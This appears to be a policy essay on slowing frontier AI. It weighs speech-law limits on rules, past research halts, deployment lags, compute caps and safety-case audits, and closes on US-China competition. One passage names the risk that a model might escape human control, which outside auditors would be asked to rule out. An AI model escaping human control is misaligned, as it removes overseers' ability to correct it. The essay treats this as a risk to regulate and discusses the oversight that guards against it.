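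Software is harder to classify because it both expresses ideas and makes machines do things. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but accepted that the government may have grounds to regulate what the code does. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government can regulate conduct in ways that incidentally burden speech if the rules serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that purpose requires.

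A limit on the number of operations a company runs in its data centres looks like a rule about conduct, so it would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. A ban on publishing a training method would be much less likely to survive. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would limit the scale of training and prohibit some AI research. The limit on training would be verified by tracking chips and how their owners use them. In the United States, the prohibition on research would be more vulnerable to challenge than the limit on training, especially if it covered papers and lectures.

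Courts have said little about whether a model's weights are speech. The weights are billions of numbers that few people can interpret, but a developer might argue that publishing them communicates something to other researchers. Rules on possession or security would avoid some of that argument because they would not depend on what the weights express.

Approval and disclosure rules could face legal challenges too. The AI Now Institute suggests that a rule triggered by the sale of an AI product may be safer than one triggered by marketing, since advertising is a form of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A duty to report hours of chip use would probably be easier to defend, because that information is more factual.

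### Short halts and open-ended ones

The 1974 halt lasted about seven months, and scientists seem to have kept it. The flu researchers of 2012 promised to pause for 60 days and waited a year. These cases suggest that people will accept a voluntary halt if they expect it to end soon, but in both cases the researchers had little to lose by waiting. Groups may be more willing to promise a short halt when they have less to lose, in which case the short term would not be the reason they kept it.

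Officials kept the European halt on crops and the US pause on funding in place for years by withholding permission or money. Stating when a halt will end seems to matter most when participants are free to leave.

Setting a date also has drawbacks. The date can arrive before anyone has solved the problem, and officials can miss their own deadlines, as they did with the pathogen policy that President Trump ordered in 2025.

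The halts on training that AI companies have announced so far are voluntary and mostly last a few weeks. The precedents give some reason to expect companies to keep short halts like these, but hardly any to expect a company to keep a voluntary halt for years while its rivals advance. Westover also doubts promises to stop later, when the danger is greater. A company that stops now visibly gives something up, which makes its intentions easier to believe. A halt that begins suddenly in an emergency might leave governments too little time to negotiate.

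A deployment lag is a waiting period for new models, with a separate end date for each model. A freeze bars a company from using any model above a set level of capability for AI research, and need not have an end date. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider compute caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag or freeze has longer-term benefits.

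### Compute caps or safety cases

Under what Westover calls safety-case-based pacing, a company that wants to deploy a model must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has addressed their concerns. Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval. They might then approve dangerous models and falsely reassure the public, or favour some companies over others.

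Westover would start with blunter limits that do not require anyone to prove a model safe. The options include a six-month lag, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, and a cap on compute for that research, perhaps at zero or at 10% of the end-of-2026 level. The time gained would go towards better security, safety work, a science of risk assessment, and an international ban on building more powerful AI until researchers know how to do it safely.

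The vague thresholds in gain-of-function policy support Westover's worry about judgement. Reactor licensing is a partial counterexample. American regulators began to license power reactors in the 1950s, long before they had good methods for estimating the chance of an accident. They compensated by requiring wide safety margins and distance from cities. But they at least understood the main ways a reactor could fail.

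According to elifland and romeo, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has argued for blocking internal deployment rather than moving compute away from capabilities research, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment. Such a system can distinguish between companies, whereas a cap restrains a developer with excellent safeguards as tightly as one with none and gives neither a reason to improve. A block that the company can lift by fixing a problem works more like a clinical hold. Even Lifland, who favours caps, would rather the government could block training than leave companies to judge their own risks.

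An economic model raises a different doubt about caps. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by no more than one further percentage point. But the regulator in the model can delay each new capability only up to a deadline, which excludes the very long delays that many supporters of caps want. Most people would also see a 51% chance of catastrophe as a reason to look for a stronger policy.

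The two approaches can be combined. Leicht recommends preparing limits on inputs, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress, then using them in sequence. He expects that alarmed politicians who find no workable plan will shut down a laboratory or ban new models. The 2025 order on pathogens, which stopped projects before officials had written the new rules, makes his prediction plausible.

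Any American cap would leave Chinese developers free to continue. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI compute, which matters more than a research lead of a few months. A cap on research would preserve most of that advantage, since a company could move chips from customers back to research if a rival came too close. The argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.

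A drug company that objects to American rules can run its first trial in Melbourne instead. A frontier AI developer would find it harder to move, because it would need somewhere else with enough chips and electricity, but a developer already in China would not need to move to avoid American rules.
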